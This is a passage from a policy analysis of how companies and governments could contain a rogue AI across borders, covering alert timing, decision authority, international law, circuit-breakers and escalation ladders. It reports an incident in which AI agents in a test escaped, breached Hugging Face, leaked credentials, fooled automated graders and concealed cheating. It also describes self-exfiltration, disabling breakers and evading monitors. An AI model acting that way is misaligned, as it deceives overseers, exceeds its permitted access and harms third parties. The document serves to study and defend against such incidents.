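Thirty minutes can also be too long. On July 11, the agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after they first extracted data from its servers. The thirty minutes start only when someone receives the page, and OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a problem, so the whole process could take an hour. The rule needs a warning from an earlier stage of the attack to work against agents that fast. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day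 before the breach. It made that estimate after studying the incident, and the monitors might do worse against behavior nobody has seen before.

Responders must also be available. July 11 was a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI is working on a way to terminate tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

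OpenAI bears most of the burden of its internal rule. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored, and a false alarm delays its own research. Customers share the burden when the company applies a similar approach to its products. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that automatically stop potentially unauthorized activity by the company's Astra model, and acknowledges that they will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A customer using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

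A cloud company in the three-country case could apply the same principle to the suspicious accounts. It would preserve the disks and suspend the accounts unless their owner could quickly explain what the copies were doing there. The owner should have to support that explanation with evidence other than logs the AI could have altered. Suspension would cut an escaped AI off from its servers at that company, and if the copies turned out to belong to a careless customer, the customer would lose some computing time.

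Governments should not extend this burden of proof to every measure. Investigators can sometimes rule out danger in a single test within half an hour, but they could hardly prove in that time that no rogue AI was running anywhere in a large data center. If officials had to close the data center whenever they lacked that proof, almost any credible rumor could shut it down. Officials who want such an expensive measure should have to show that the danger is likely enough, and the harm from waiting great enough, to justify it.

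## Who gives the order and by what authority

Someone has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to justify a measure, and the companies that receive the order have to accept that person's authority to give it. Chatham House compared responses to three past crises and found that a recognized authority can make decisions quickly, whereas a response fragments or stalls when people dispute who is in charge.

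In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and expertise to coordinate emergency lending and bank guarantees. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not enforce anything, and governments' responses ranged from Sweden's mainly voluntary measures to China's mandatory quarantines. The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and no international institution had jurisdiction over it. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent researcher stopped the attack that evening by buying a domain name.

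These cases only weakly support the finding. Chatham House mainly studied which crises lead to lasting reform, and the finance ministries had the advantage of offering banks money. Companies are more likely to question an official's authority when ordered to disconnect their customers.

### Six possible decision-makers

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, because none of these bodies has had to contain a rogue AI across borders.

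| Candidate | What it knows | How fast it could act | Whom it can bind | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its past failures, but little about other companies' servers | Minutes, on its own systems | Its staff, and customers through contracts | Owners, regulators, courts |
| National AI safety authority | Test results and incident reports that companies share | Hours, with staff on call | Companies in its country, if the law gives it that power | A minister or legislature |
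| Head of government | What advisers report | Minutes to hours after a briefing | People and companies in the country, within the law | Voters, legislature, courts |
| Standing technical panel | Evidence from several countries | Hours, with members on call | Nobody | The governments that appoint it |
| UN-anchored body | What member states choose to share | Days or longer | Usually nobody without member states' consent | Member states |
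| New treaty agency | What the treaty obliges members to disclose | Hours, if its head can act alone | Member states, within the treaty | Member states |

Chatham House points out that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Officials therefore need the developer's evidence, even though the developer has a stake in the decision.

A national authority doesn't need a long history to lead a response. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new when WannaCry struck, yet it could coordinate the British response because people trusted its expertise. Chatham House warns that politicians would have to deal with competing claims to authority among national institutions. Otherwise a telecom regulator, a cybersecurity agency and an AI institute might each claim the right to decide, or each leave the decision to the others.

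A UN body would have the widest membership, which could reassure countries that distrust both Washington and Beijing. But Chatham House expects multilateral deliberation to be too slow for an emergency, and suggests using it beforehand to agree on common language and red lines. The UN Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

Governments could give a new treaty agency emergency powers from the start. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposes a ban on building superintelligence and would let the agency's director-general change limits on AI training immediately. Keeping a change beyond thirty days would require the approval of a 15-member council.

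None of the six candidates both understands the incident and can bind everyone involved, so a playbook would have to divide the decision among several of them.

### Three ways to divide the decision

Gruetzemacher proposes that more severe measures against an AI that actively resists control should require higher approval. A company's duty manager might suspend an account and a national authority might isolate a data center, while disconnecting a region might require a head of government's approval. For the most extreme measures, such as shutting down power grids, he would require extremely high confidence in the facts and the highest level of political authorization.

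This keeps small decisions fast but makes the largest ones slowest. Gruetzemacher concedes that investigators may be unlikely to reach such confidence quickly. Small measures can also add up. If forty cloud companies each suspended a thousand accounts, the disruption might be as great as closing a data center, even though nobody senior had approved it. The rule should therefore count the combined effect of related measures.

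A two-key design requires both a technical finding and a political decision before anyone can invoke emergency powers or shut anything down. A technical body assesses how likely it is that an uncontrolled AI is responsible and what each measure would achieve. A political leader decides whether the country should bear the harm the measures would cause.

Requiring experts to confirm the danger and leaders to approve the measure makes action less likely in a false alarm, but also in a real emergency. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the two groups make mistakes independently. If experts wrongly confirm the danger in 10 percent of false alarms and leaders wrongly approve the measure in 20 percent, it goes ahead in only 2 percent of false alarms (0.1 × 0.2). If experts confirm the danger in time in 90 percent of real emergencies and leaders approve in time in 80 percent, the measure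 goes ahead in only 72 percent of real emergencies (0.9 × 0.8).

That tradeoff makes sense for a measure that would do great harm in a false alarm, but not for suspending a few accounts. The benefit also shrinks if both keyholders rely on the same evidence. If an AI had falsified the developer's logs, the experts and the leader might make the same mistake.

The third design is a default that applies when nobody can reach the leaders. Gruetzemacher suggests that if an AI is about to disempower humanity and responders cannot coordinate with the people who control the infrastructure, protocols may need to default to the most extreme measures. The AI might have cut communications itself, and responders who waited for instructions would then never act.

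However, an earthquake or a broken cable could also keep a government from answering, and an attacker who wanted a blackout might only have to cut the phone lines. Gruetzemacher expects measures this extreme to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, so silence is very weak grounds for taking them. It would be safer to default to a low-impact, reversible measure and pass the larger decision to a named deputy. The playbook would also need to require a record of who failed to answer, or a leader who feared blame could stay silent and let the default take effect.

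### The order in the three-country case

Suppose France, Canada and China have accepted a playbook that combines the three designs. When the French cloud company finds the first copy, its duty manager preserves the disks and suspends the accounts. The manager can do this without any government's permission if the customer's contract allows it.

After the Canadian and Chinese companies find copies too, a technical panel from the three countries examines the evidence and sends the same finding to Paris, Ottawa and Beijing. If the panel recommends isolating the data centers, each government decides only for its own territory. If the responsible official in Beijing does not answer within, say, two hours, the Chinese company suspends the accounts by default, but its data center stays online until the official or a deputy decides.

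If China had not accepted the playbook, other countries could not treat a lack of response from Beijing as permission to act in China. France and Canada could still block traffic between their own networks and the Chinese servers.

### Existing powers over networks

International law already allows governments to restrict communications. Article 34 of the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, recognizes a member state's right to cut off, in accordance with its national law, private communications that may appear dangerous to its security. Under Article 35, a state may suspend international service generally, or only for certain routes or kinds of traffic, including outgoing, incoming and transit traffic. It must immediately notify every other member state through the ITU's secretary-general. Under Article 36, member states accept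 no responsibility toward users, particularly for damages.

These articles permit a government to act but do not require it to. France could block traffic from China, but could not use Article 35 to make China disconnect a server. The articles also set no standard of evidence beyond apparent danger, and no time limit. They concern communication, so an AI on a disconnected server could keep running.

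Article 40 of the International Telecommunication Union's constitution requires international telecommunication services to give absolute priority to communications about safety of life. The constitution does not explain how a government should honor that duty while suspending service, so a playbook would have to keep emergency lines open. States that disagreed about a suspension could negotiate or go to arbitration, but the incident might be over before they settled the dispute.

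Each government also needs authority under its own law. In the United States, section 706 of the Communications Act, codified as section 606 of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, gives the president separate powers over radio and wire communications. The president can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, but can close wire facilities only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. The power over wire facilities expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends, and Congress can end it sooner.

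JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes several of the section's powers as sweeping and perhaps troubling. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls them nebulous, little used and largely forgotten. The broader power would be less useful for containing a rogue AI because it does not cover the cables that data centers mainly depend on. A rogue AI with no state behind it would not obviously create the threat of war that would let a president use the wire power. Proclaiming such a threat anyway might alarm China just when the United States needed its help, a conflict that troubled participants in RAND's exercises.

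Section 706 leaves other gaps:

- It covers facilities within US jurisdiction, and does not mention data centers or AI.
- The president has delegated these powers to the director of the White House science office, but the president must still issue the necessary proclamation, so the delegation is not a default for a president nobody can reach.
- It protects carriers from liability when they give priority to essential communications in wartime, but contains no similar protection for a company that closes a facility.
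- It provides compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, but does not mention compensation for closing one.
- A company that refuses an order faces a fine of at most $5,000, or $20,000 if it intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country.

A playbook would need new legislation to fill these gaps.

### Consent given in advance

Legal power does not settle whether it is right to harm people before anyone has confirmed the facts. The case for pre-authorization rests on four premises:

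1. If governments always wait for confirmation, they will sometimes act too late to contain a rogue AI.
2. A state can agree in advance to accept specified measures on incomplete evidence.
3. If officials follow the agreed procedure honestly, that agreement justifies the harm they do, even if the alarm proves false.
4. Governments can protect states that have not agreed, or have some other justification for harming them.

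The need for speed is the easiest premise to accept, at least for an AI that spreads quickly. Agreeing in advance also has a fairly strong legal basis. Consent is one of six circumstances in which international law excuses an otherwise wrongful act (Arimatsu and Schmitt 2021, *The Plea of Necessity*). If China had agreed to let a foreign team inspect certain servers after a stated trigger, the inspection would not violate its sovereignty.

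Whether consent justifies a mistake depends on what the state agreed to. A state that accepts action "against a rogue AI" has not clearly accepted action against a careless customer. But it can agree to a procedure that allows action on reasonable suspicion, knowing that some suspicions will be wrong. The agreement would have to name the measures allowed, the evidence required and the limits, because a government that consented to "whatever is necessary" would know almost nothing about the harm it was accepting.

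The people harmed by a containment measure, such as patients in a French hospital that loses its network, have usually not agreed to it. Governments impose risks on citizens in other emergencies, but they justify this through laws, elections and courts. A secret agreement between security agencies could satisfy international law and still lack this justification.

States might also want to withdraw their consent once an incident begins. Other governments cannot rely on the playbook if states can withdraw at any moment, but a state that gives up this right loses some control over its own territory when it matters most. A compromise would bar withdrawal for a few hours for minimally disruptive, reversible measures, and require fresh consent for severe ones.

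### What governments owe to states that never signed

A playbook can harm countries that had no part in it. For example, if a small country's internet traffic passes through France, France could largely disconnect that country by suspending traffic in transit, which Article 35 of the ITU constitution allows. The article would require France only to give immediate notice.

Notice alone seems inadequate when a plan harms an innocent country that did not help write it. That country should also receive the evidence, a chance to object, a route for emergency communications and help restoring service. Compensation would make the plan fairer and give the signatories a reason to consider losses outside their own countries when they decide.

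It also matters who helps write the plan. Chatham House found that developing countries had little influence over the financial rules written after the 2008 crisis, although the crisis had hurt many of them. If a few rich allies wrote the playbook, they could agree on it quickly, but other countries might find it hard to accept. The allies could reduce this problem by letting other countries comment beforehand and join later, but they would still lack the consent of any country that refused.

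### The plea of necessity

A government that wanted to act inside another country without that country's consent might plead necessity. Under the law of state responsibility, this plea can excuse a state for breaking an international obligation in a grave emergency. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the obligation as one owed to a state in less peril.

Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that governments often overlook necessity as a response to cyberattacks. Self-defense requires an armed attack, and lawyers dispute whether it covers attackers with no state behind them. States may take countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful, only in response to another state's wrongdoing. Necessity depends on the danger, whoever or whatever caused it, so it could in principle cover a rogue AI. It can even excuse action that affects a state that did nothing wrong.

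The conditions are strict. Suppose French government hackers delete the copies on the Chinese servers on the first day of the three-country case, without asking the Chinese government.

| Condition for necessity | France's position on the first day |
|---|---|
| An essential interest is at stake | Power, water and banking could qualify, but the copies have not affected them |
| The danger is grave and imminent | Doubtful, because nobody knows who or what started the copies |
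| Breaking the obligation is the only way to protect the interest | No, because France can still call Beijing or block traffic at its own border |
| The act does not seriously impair other states' essential interests | Deleting a few copies probably would not, but disabling a data center might |
| The obligation does not rule out necessity | This depends on the obligation, and on whether the act amounts to force |
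| The state did not contribute to the emergency | France apparently did not, but the developer's home country might have more difficulty |

France would probably fail. It would have a much better case a week later if agents on those servers were shutting down French hospitals and Beijing had refused to help.

*Plea of necessity*, a page from the cyber defense research center CCDCOE, lists national positions that allow some action under uncertainty. Germany holds that a state may invoke necessity before it has clearly established where an attack came from, but should keep trying to find out. The Netherlands does not require damage to have occurred, but the threat must be imminent and objectively verifiable. Norway would in some circumstances allow an injured state to disrupt an attack that uses infrastructure in a third country. However, Norway's example concerns an operation that breaks international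 law, and an AI acting alone might not break it. Sweden expects necessity to be available only rarely.

The Dutch government cites the loss of virtually the entire internet as an example of harm that might justify a plea of necessity. The same example counts against using the plea for a very large shutdown, since taking most of the internet offline would seriously impair the essential interests of other states.

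Necessity may also require more certainty than a cost-benefit calculation. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, the threat must be objectively likely, not just something officials fear is possible. In the earlier example of a fast-spreading AI, a large shutdown was worth ordering at any probability above 11 percent. The law gives no figure for "likely", but it would be hard to argue that 11 percent is enough. Advance consent could cover action at that probability, which makes it much more useful than necessity for early containment.

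The plea of necessity has two further limits. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* argues that necessity provides no separate legal basis for military action, so it would not justify bombing a data center. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an experts' guide to the law of cyber operations, leaves that question open. Necessity also excuses a breach only while the danger lasts, so a government could not rely on it to keep another country's network offline afterward.

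Some governments may prefer to keep the rules on sovereignty vague. Kurosaki (2026) writes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that a strict rule protects a state from foreign cyber intrusion but also restricts its own operations abroad. Britain has questioned whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace. On that view, remotely deleting a few copies of a rogue AI might need no legal justification, but Britain would also have weaker grounds to object if another government deleted copies from servers in London.

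Acting alone may also fail for practical reasons. Vermeer, a RAND researcher who studied technical options against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide, concluded that unilateral action at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient. If France deleted the copies in China, it might destroy evidence of where other copies were, and China would have less reason to help find them.

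## Automatic circuit-breakers and ordered escalation

A government or company with the authority to contain an AI also has to choose how its measures start and end. A circuit-breaker trips automatically, and its operators can reset it quickly. On an escalation ladder, officials order increasingly severe measures, each requiring approval from a higher level. Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, assigns each response to a different kind of incident.

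### Accidents and adversaries

In accidental loss of control, automated systems react to one another faster than people can follow, and an error grows as it passes between them, even though no AI is trying to escape. Gruetzemacher compares this to a flash crash, in which trading programs drive prices down within minutes. The remedy is to slow or separate the systems, investigate, and reconnect them. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have automatic mechanisms of this kind.

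In adversarial loss of control, an AI works against the people trying to control it and might lie to them, resist shutdown or hide copies of itself. If a step on the ladder were lifted quickly, such an AI would only have to wait, so each step stays in force until investigators have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher borrows the ladder from the nuclear strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling, who used it to describe how a state could show resolve while leaving both sides a way to back down. Against an AI, the ladder mainly serves to keep the response proportionate and settle who must approve each step.

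Some simple mathematics shows why an automatic brake suits an accident. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a branching-process model to study when one compromised AI agent can start an outbreak among others. In the simplest model of this type, each affected agent affects *R* others on average, and the outbreak dies out if *R* is below 1. A circuit-breaker that blocks a fraction *b* of the contacts between agents reduces *R* to *R*(1 − *b*), so it stops the outbreak if

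*b* > 1 − 1/*R*

If *R* is 3, blocking just over two-thirds of contacts is enough to make the spread shrink, and nobody has to find every affected agent. But the calculation assumes that the agents don't respond to the block. An adversarial AI could look for new routes, or spread slowly enough to stay under the limit that trips the breaker.

### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by the containment they need. He groups circuit-breakers by whether a company, a country or several countries would operate them, so their places in this table are approximate.

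| Class | Reach of the measures | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Ladder steps against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | Limits on how fast an AI can act; automatic off switches; compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems; defensive AI |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on data centers, networks or robots | Dividing networks; emergency shutdown of AI across a sector or several countries | Dividing or closing networks; denying the AI computing power; joint international action |
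| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Generally unsuitable, because a false alarm would do so much harm | Shutting down power and production |

A Class 0 incident can still be very damaging. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an agent in a data center spreads malware that exploits many unknown software flaws. Staff notice and terminate the agent without anyone having to restrict critical infrastructure, but the malware may already have done great harm.

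He expects a large jump from Class 0 to Class 1. He thinks officials would rarely need to restrict only two or three data centers, because an AI that has spread beyond one has probably spread to many.

Gruetzemacher also suggests that a class of measures becomes justified when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measures would cause. This rule works better if officials count the loss they expect the measure to prevent. If they counted only damage that had already happened, they would wait for $50 billion of harm before ordering a shutdown costing $50 billion, which is the same delay that is the main fault of triggers that wait for harm.

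### Speed, capability and entrenchment

Two matrices then sort incidents, one for accidents and one for adversaries. Both use "systemic entrenchment", or how deeply the AI is embedded in infrastructure, as one scale. The other scale for accidents is how fast events move and how tightly the systems depend on one another, while for adversaries it is the AI's strategic capability.

| Incident | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
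|---|---|---|
| Accidental, fast | Cascade event: a feedback loop among several AI systems outruns human oversight | Emergent autonomous dynamics: systems across several kinds of infrastructure start to coordinate without a plan |
| Accidental, slow | Minor failure: oversight weakens, but people have a clear way to restore it | Slow capture: over years, society comes to depend on AI and loses the skills to manage without it |
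| Adversarial, highly capable | Self-exfiltration window: the AI has just become independent but still needs computers that responders can identify | Entrenched rogue AI: it has prepared for countermeasures and may control money or physical assets |
| Adversarial, less capable | Nuisance rogue: the AI resists shutdown but is easy to contain | Swarm: simple self-copying agents occupy cloud servers and consumer devices |

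Responders could use past test results and the locations of known copies to estimate an AI's capability and entrenchment before it hurt anyone. That is an advantage over the scales in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, which measure how severe and persistent the harm is.

The self-exfiltration window is a strong argument for acting early. Class 1 measures are designed for an AI that depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. As the AI makes more copies of itself and moves toward deep entrenchment, it may no longer depend on that infrastructure.

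Slow capture doesn't fit the framework well. Gruetzemacher classes it as accidental, but dependence that builds up over years produces no sudden change for a circuit-breaker to detect, and resetting the system would not restore people's lost skills.

### Are circuit-breakers politically cheap?

Gruetzemacher argues that developers and governments could build circuit-breakers now with relatively little political difficulty, because people already accept similar devices in markets, power grids and nuclear plants. Preparing an escalation ladder is politically difficult because it requires authorization at the national security level.

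Circuit-breakers with ordered escalation are a convincing proposal for systems with a single operator. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began developing tools that let staff halt tests by the type of work, agent or task. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit-breakers for a marketplace where AI agents trade services. They would trip if, for example, transactions between agents suddenly multiplied or one group took an unusual share of the resources. The first response might be to limit how often certain agents could act, and the last would be to pause all nonessential activity. Full operation could resume once someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, which would give people time to react before any breaker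 tripped.

Both proposals are harder to apply to a rogue AI. A stock exchange can halt trading on its own system, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that when agents from several organizations share an environment, no single organization can reach all of them. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes keeping its marketplace separate from the open internet and tying every agent to a verified legal owner, but a copy running on untraceable accounts would be outside that marketplace. Gruetzemacher's list of circuit-breakers includes simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, which would need much the same diplomacy as an escalation ladder. His claim about political cost is therefore strongest for Class 0.

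Developers may also build safeguards that never run. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* audited academic trading systems that use language models. One included a contest mechanism that the rest of the program never called, and another had its cautious mode disabled in the code. None of the systems enforced a stop-loss, a rule that limits losses, outside the language model, so any such limit could fail if the model malfunctioned.

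A circuit-breaker can do damage even when it works. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes stop commands that arrive after other automated systems have picked up the harmful output, and commands that interrupt an operation between its destructive and constructive phases. If a breaker stopped a hospital's software after it had deleted old records but before it had written the new ones, staff would have neither set. Fast circuit-breakers need safe stopping points, which engineers have to design for each system.

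### Failing into disconnection

Gruetzemacher's most specific design rule is that a compromised circuit-breaker should leave the AI disconnected. Otherwise, an AI could keep running by disabling the breaker.

One way to follow the rule is to make continued operation depend on a signal that people control. A server might need a new signed permission every ten minutes to stay online, so an AI that destroyed the permission system would cut itself off. Gruetzemacher suggests a similar requirement for autonomous robots, enforced in hardware or firmware (the basic software built into a device). Smith and colleagues report that some participants in RAND's exercises thought shutdown switches would have to be physically part of a machine, in case an attacker had taken over its software.

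But an ordinary fault in the permission system would also disconnect legitimate users, and an attacker could cause such a fault deliberately. Engineers could limit the damage by applying the rule only to the data center servers that run AI.

The rule would be dangerous for Class 2 measures. If an automatic breaker controlled a power grid and disconnected the grid whenever it failed, a software error could black out a country. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic breakers for these measures, but would consider one with an extreme threshold as a last resort.

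### Choosing the wrong response

The Hugging Face break-in doesn't clearly belong to either type. It looked adversarial to Hugging Face, which described a swarm of short-lived computing environments, control software that moved itself between public services, and decoy activity among more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI saw the incident more as an accident, and blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, long-running agents, and messages between those agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. But the agents also planned to deceive, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a lead agent that often assigned others to conceal their cheating. OpenAI found that the agents were trying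 to fool the automated graders, but found little sign that they tried to thwart human reviewers.

OpenAI's response on July 5 resembled quickly resetting a tripped circuit-breaker. The internal software store that the agents had misused failed late on July 4 after their sustained activity, which staff noticed only while restoring the store. Staff brought a rebuilt store online and soon let the tests resume. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed, but the agents were back on the internet early on July 8 and had a new message board 16 hours later. If OpenAI had treated the agents as adversaries, it would have kept the tests off until it checked for other routes out. That would have delayed its research but probably prevented the break-in on July 11.

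The opposite mistake is to respond to an accident as if a hostile AI had caused it. A cascade could finish while officials were still seeking approval for the next step of escalation. They might then keep networks closed until someone proved that no hostile AI remained, and this could take a very long time if none had ever existed.

### The first hours in three countries

In the three-country case, responders don't know which matrix to use. If the model copied itself, the incident probably belongs in the self-exfiltration window. If a customer was careless, it would be a minor accidental failure. If thieves are running the copies, neither matrix applies, because people are in control of the AI.

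The severity class is unclear too. Suspending a few accounts is a Class 0 measure at each company, but the copies are in three data centers, the situation Gruetzemacher considers unlikely. A playbook could avoid this problem by classifying each measure by the disruption it causes and addressing separately which countries need to cooperate.

The no-regret first step is still to suspend the accounts and preserve the disks. The three explanations differ mainly in when it is safe to undo that step. The companies could therefore use a circuit-breaker to trigger it immediately, before anyone knows which explanation is correct. Reversing it would follow the rules of ordered escalation, and nobody could do so until investigators had ruled out an adversary.

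When in doubt, assuming that an adversary is involved costs little if the measure affects a few accounts, but a lot if it affects whole data centers. If isolating each data center cost a hypothetical $200 million a day, isolating all three would cost $600 million a day, so officials would need a date for reviewing the order.

Meanwhile, investigators could watch how the copies respond to being blocked. A copy that is only malfunctioning will probably stop or repeat the same failed action. An AI that tries new routes or alters its records requires the adversarial response, whatever its goals. This test would have helped participants in RAND's exercises, who still had to guess the AI's motives after learning that it was responsible. An AI could evade the test by staying quiet, so inactivity alone should not justify a reset.

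Responders would need to analyze this behavior quickly. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own computers. A playbook should make sure responders have a suitable model before an incident.

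### Detection and geopolitics

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't cover how to detect or confirm an incident, or how to tell whether it is accidental or adversarial. Exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France suggest that having to agree on an incident's type before acting could cause long delays. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 officials in each country acted as a cabinet in a scenario where criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to check the developer's account of the model's risks.

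The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels cover some of this earlier stage. Its *Q&A* explains that they should help policymakers recognize when to pause and intervene before the danger grows. The indicators behind the levels might also help distinguish adversaries from accidents. Deception and resistance to shutdown point toward an adversary, while gradual drift away from safe behavior could be an accident.

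Gruetzemacher also leaves out international coordination, although he recognizes that no single country could manage a major, deeply entrenched incident without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. If France moved to Class 1 and cut its network links to China while China remained at Class 0, the AI could keep running on Chinese servers. Beijing might also see the move as hostile, since governments have long used escalation ladders to signal to one another. To prevent this, France would need to have told China in advance what each step meant and what would end it.

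## What clouds, network carriers and states could do

If France decided to cut its network links to China to contain a rogue AI, French carriers would have to carry out the decision, and they would disconnect many people who had nothing to do with the incident. The cloud company that owns the servers running copies of the AI could stop those copies by disconnecting a few machines. Parties closer to the servers an AI runs on can usually take narrower measures. Carriers and governments matter most when nobody closer is able or willing to act.

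| Party | Measure | Effect sought | Cooperation needed | Side effects | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revoke credentials; pause its own copies of the model | Cut off stolen access; prevent more escapes | Its staff and the clouds that host the model | Customers lose the model or have to replace credentials | Hours to weeks |
| Cloud company | Suspend accounts; isolate particular servers | Stop known copies | None, if the contract allows it | One customer loses service | Easy, if the disks survive |
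| Cloud company or site owner | Isolate or power down a cluster or data center | Stop copies that nobody can pinpoint | Other companies on the site, network and power suppliers | Every customer there loses service | Hours or longer, with some lost work |
| Chip makers and licensing authorities | Let chips' operating licenses lapse | Stop chips whose owner won't act | All makers of advanced chips, and their governments | Everyone using those chips loses service | Quick in principle |
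| Carriers | Filter traffic to and from particular addresses | Isolate servers whose owner won't act | Every network that gives the servers a path | Others sharing the addresses lose service | Usually quick |
| Carriers | Disconnect a region | Slow an AI's spread across a border | All carriers and cable operators serving the region | Payments, public safety and industry suffer | Links can return quickly; the harm may last |
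| Governments | Coordinated orders | Make companies in several countries act together | Each government and the companies it can bind | Depends on what they order | By withdrawing the order |
| Governments | Sabotage or military force | Destroy the AI's hardware or power supply | None, at least in theory | Deaths, retaliation, lost evidence | Impossible |

### Developers and clouds

The developer in the three-country case can't switch off the copies, but it can make them less dangerous and stop more from appearing. It could revoke any passwords or access keys the copies might hold, and pause its own copies of the model until it knew how the others got out. OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers training runs as well as tests.

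Revoking credentials makes work for people outside the company. Hugging Face replaced the credentials affected by the intrusion, began replacing others as a precaution, and recommended that users replace their own access tokens. A legitimate program that relies on a revoked credential stops working until its owner installs a new one. But nobody has to undo the measure afterward, because the new credentials stay in use.

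Companies can also buy tools for stopping their own agents. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. That range suits a playbook, which should start with the narrowest measure that works. The tool couldn't stop an escaped copy on somebody else's servers, though, and an operator has to notice a problem before stopping anything. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

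Suspending an account stops the copies running under it, but whoever or whatever opened the account may open another one within minutes. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, take up this problem in an appendix on emergency shutdown. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is mostly about halting AI development, but the appendix concerns AIs that are already loose. It lists four kinds of measures:

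- tracking down the hardware that a rogue AI is running on
- reducing its spread
- last-resort shutdowns
- circuit-breakers on infrastructure such as stock markets and power grids

To limit a rogue AI's spread, Barnett and colleagues suggest strong identity checks, or proof that a customer is human, for services it might use, such as cloud computing, online banking and freelance hiring sites. An AI with money but no legal identity would then find it harder to rent new servers or pay someone to set them up. They also mention publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AIs. Identity checks would delay honest customers and exclude some who had good reasons to stay anonymous. The checks would also need to be widely adopted, since an AI could rent servers from any cloud company that didn't use them.

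The other steps depend on tracking the rogue AI. In the optimistic scenario, the AI has reached only a few data centers, and responders use its network addresses to find them. In the pessimistic scenario, copies run on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Tools that recognize AI-written text might help, but Barnett and colleagues think tracking a rogue AI could be effectively impossible.

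If responders know which building the copies are in but not which machines, they can isolate a cluster (a group of linked servers) or the whole site. Barnett and colleagues call shutting down data centers relatively straightforward technically, provided the AI is confined to them. Isolation is usually the better first step because it stops the AI from reaching anyone while leaving the machines on, so investigators can still examine the machines' working memory. Powering down erases that memory but leaves the model's weights on the disks, so the AI could start again when the power returned unless it had been removed.

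### Chips that need a license

A cloud company can switch off its own chips. A data center is harder to shut down if its owner refuses to cooperate or can't be identified. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid authorization, according to Axios. If the authorities stopped renewing a chip's "operating license", it would stop running, wherever it was and whoever owned it.

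Under this scheme, processors would follow the rule that a broken safeguard should leave the AI disconnected. The shutdown would be easy to reverse in principle, because the authorities could issue a new license. But the license would only control whether a chip runs at all, so it couldn't single out one model. In the three-country case, letting the licenses lapse would stop every customer on the affected chips, whereas the cloud companies could suspend a few accounts. An attacker who took over the licensing system could also shut down many legitimate computers at once.

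Governments might find the chips easier to regulate than the models. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* points out that only a few firms can make advanced AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds one of the key machines used to make them. A rule binding those firms would cover most new chips, but not chips already in use unless their makers could add the mechanism to them.

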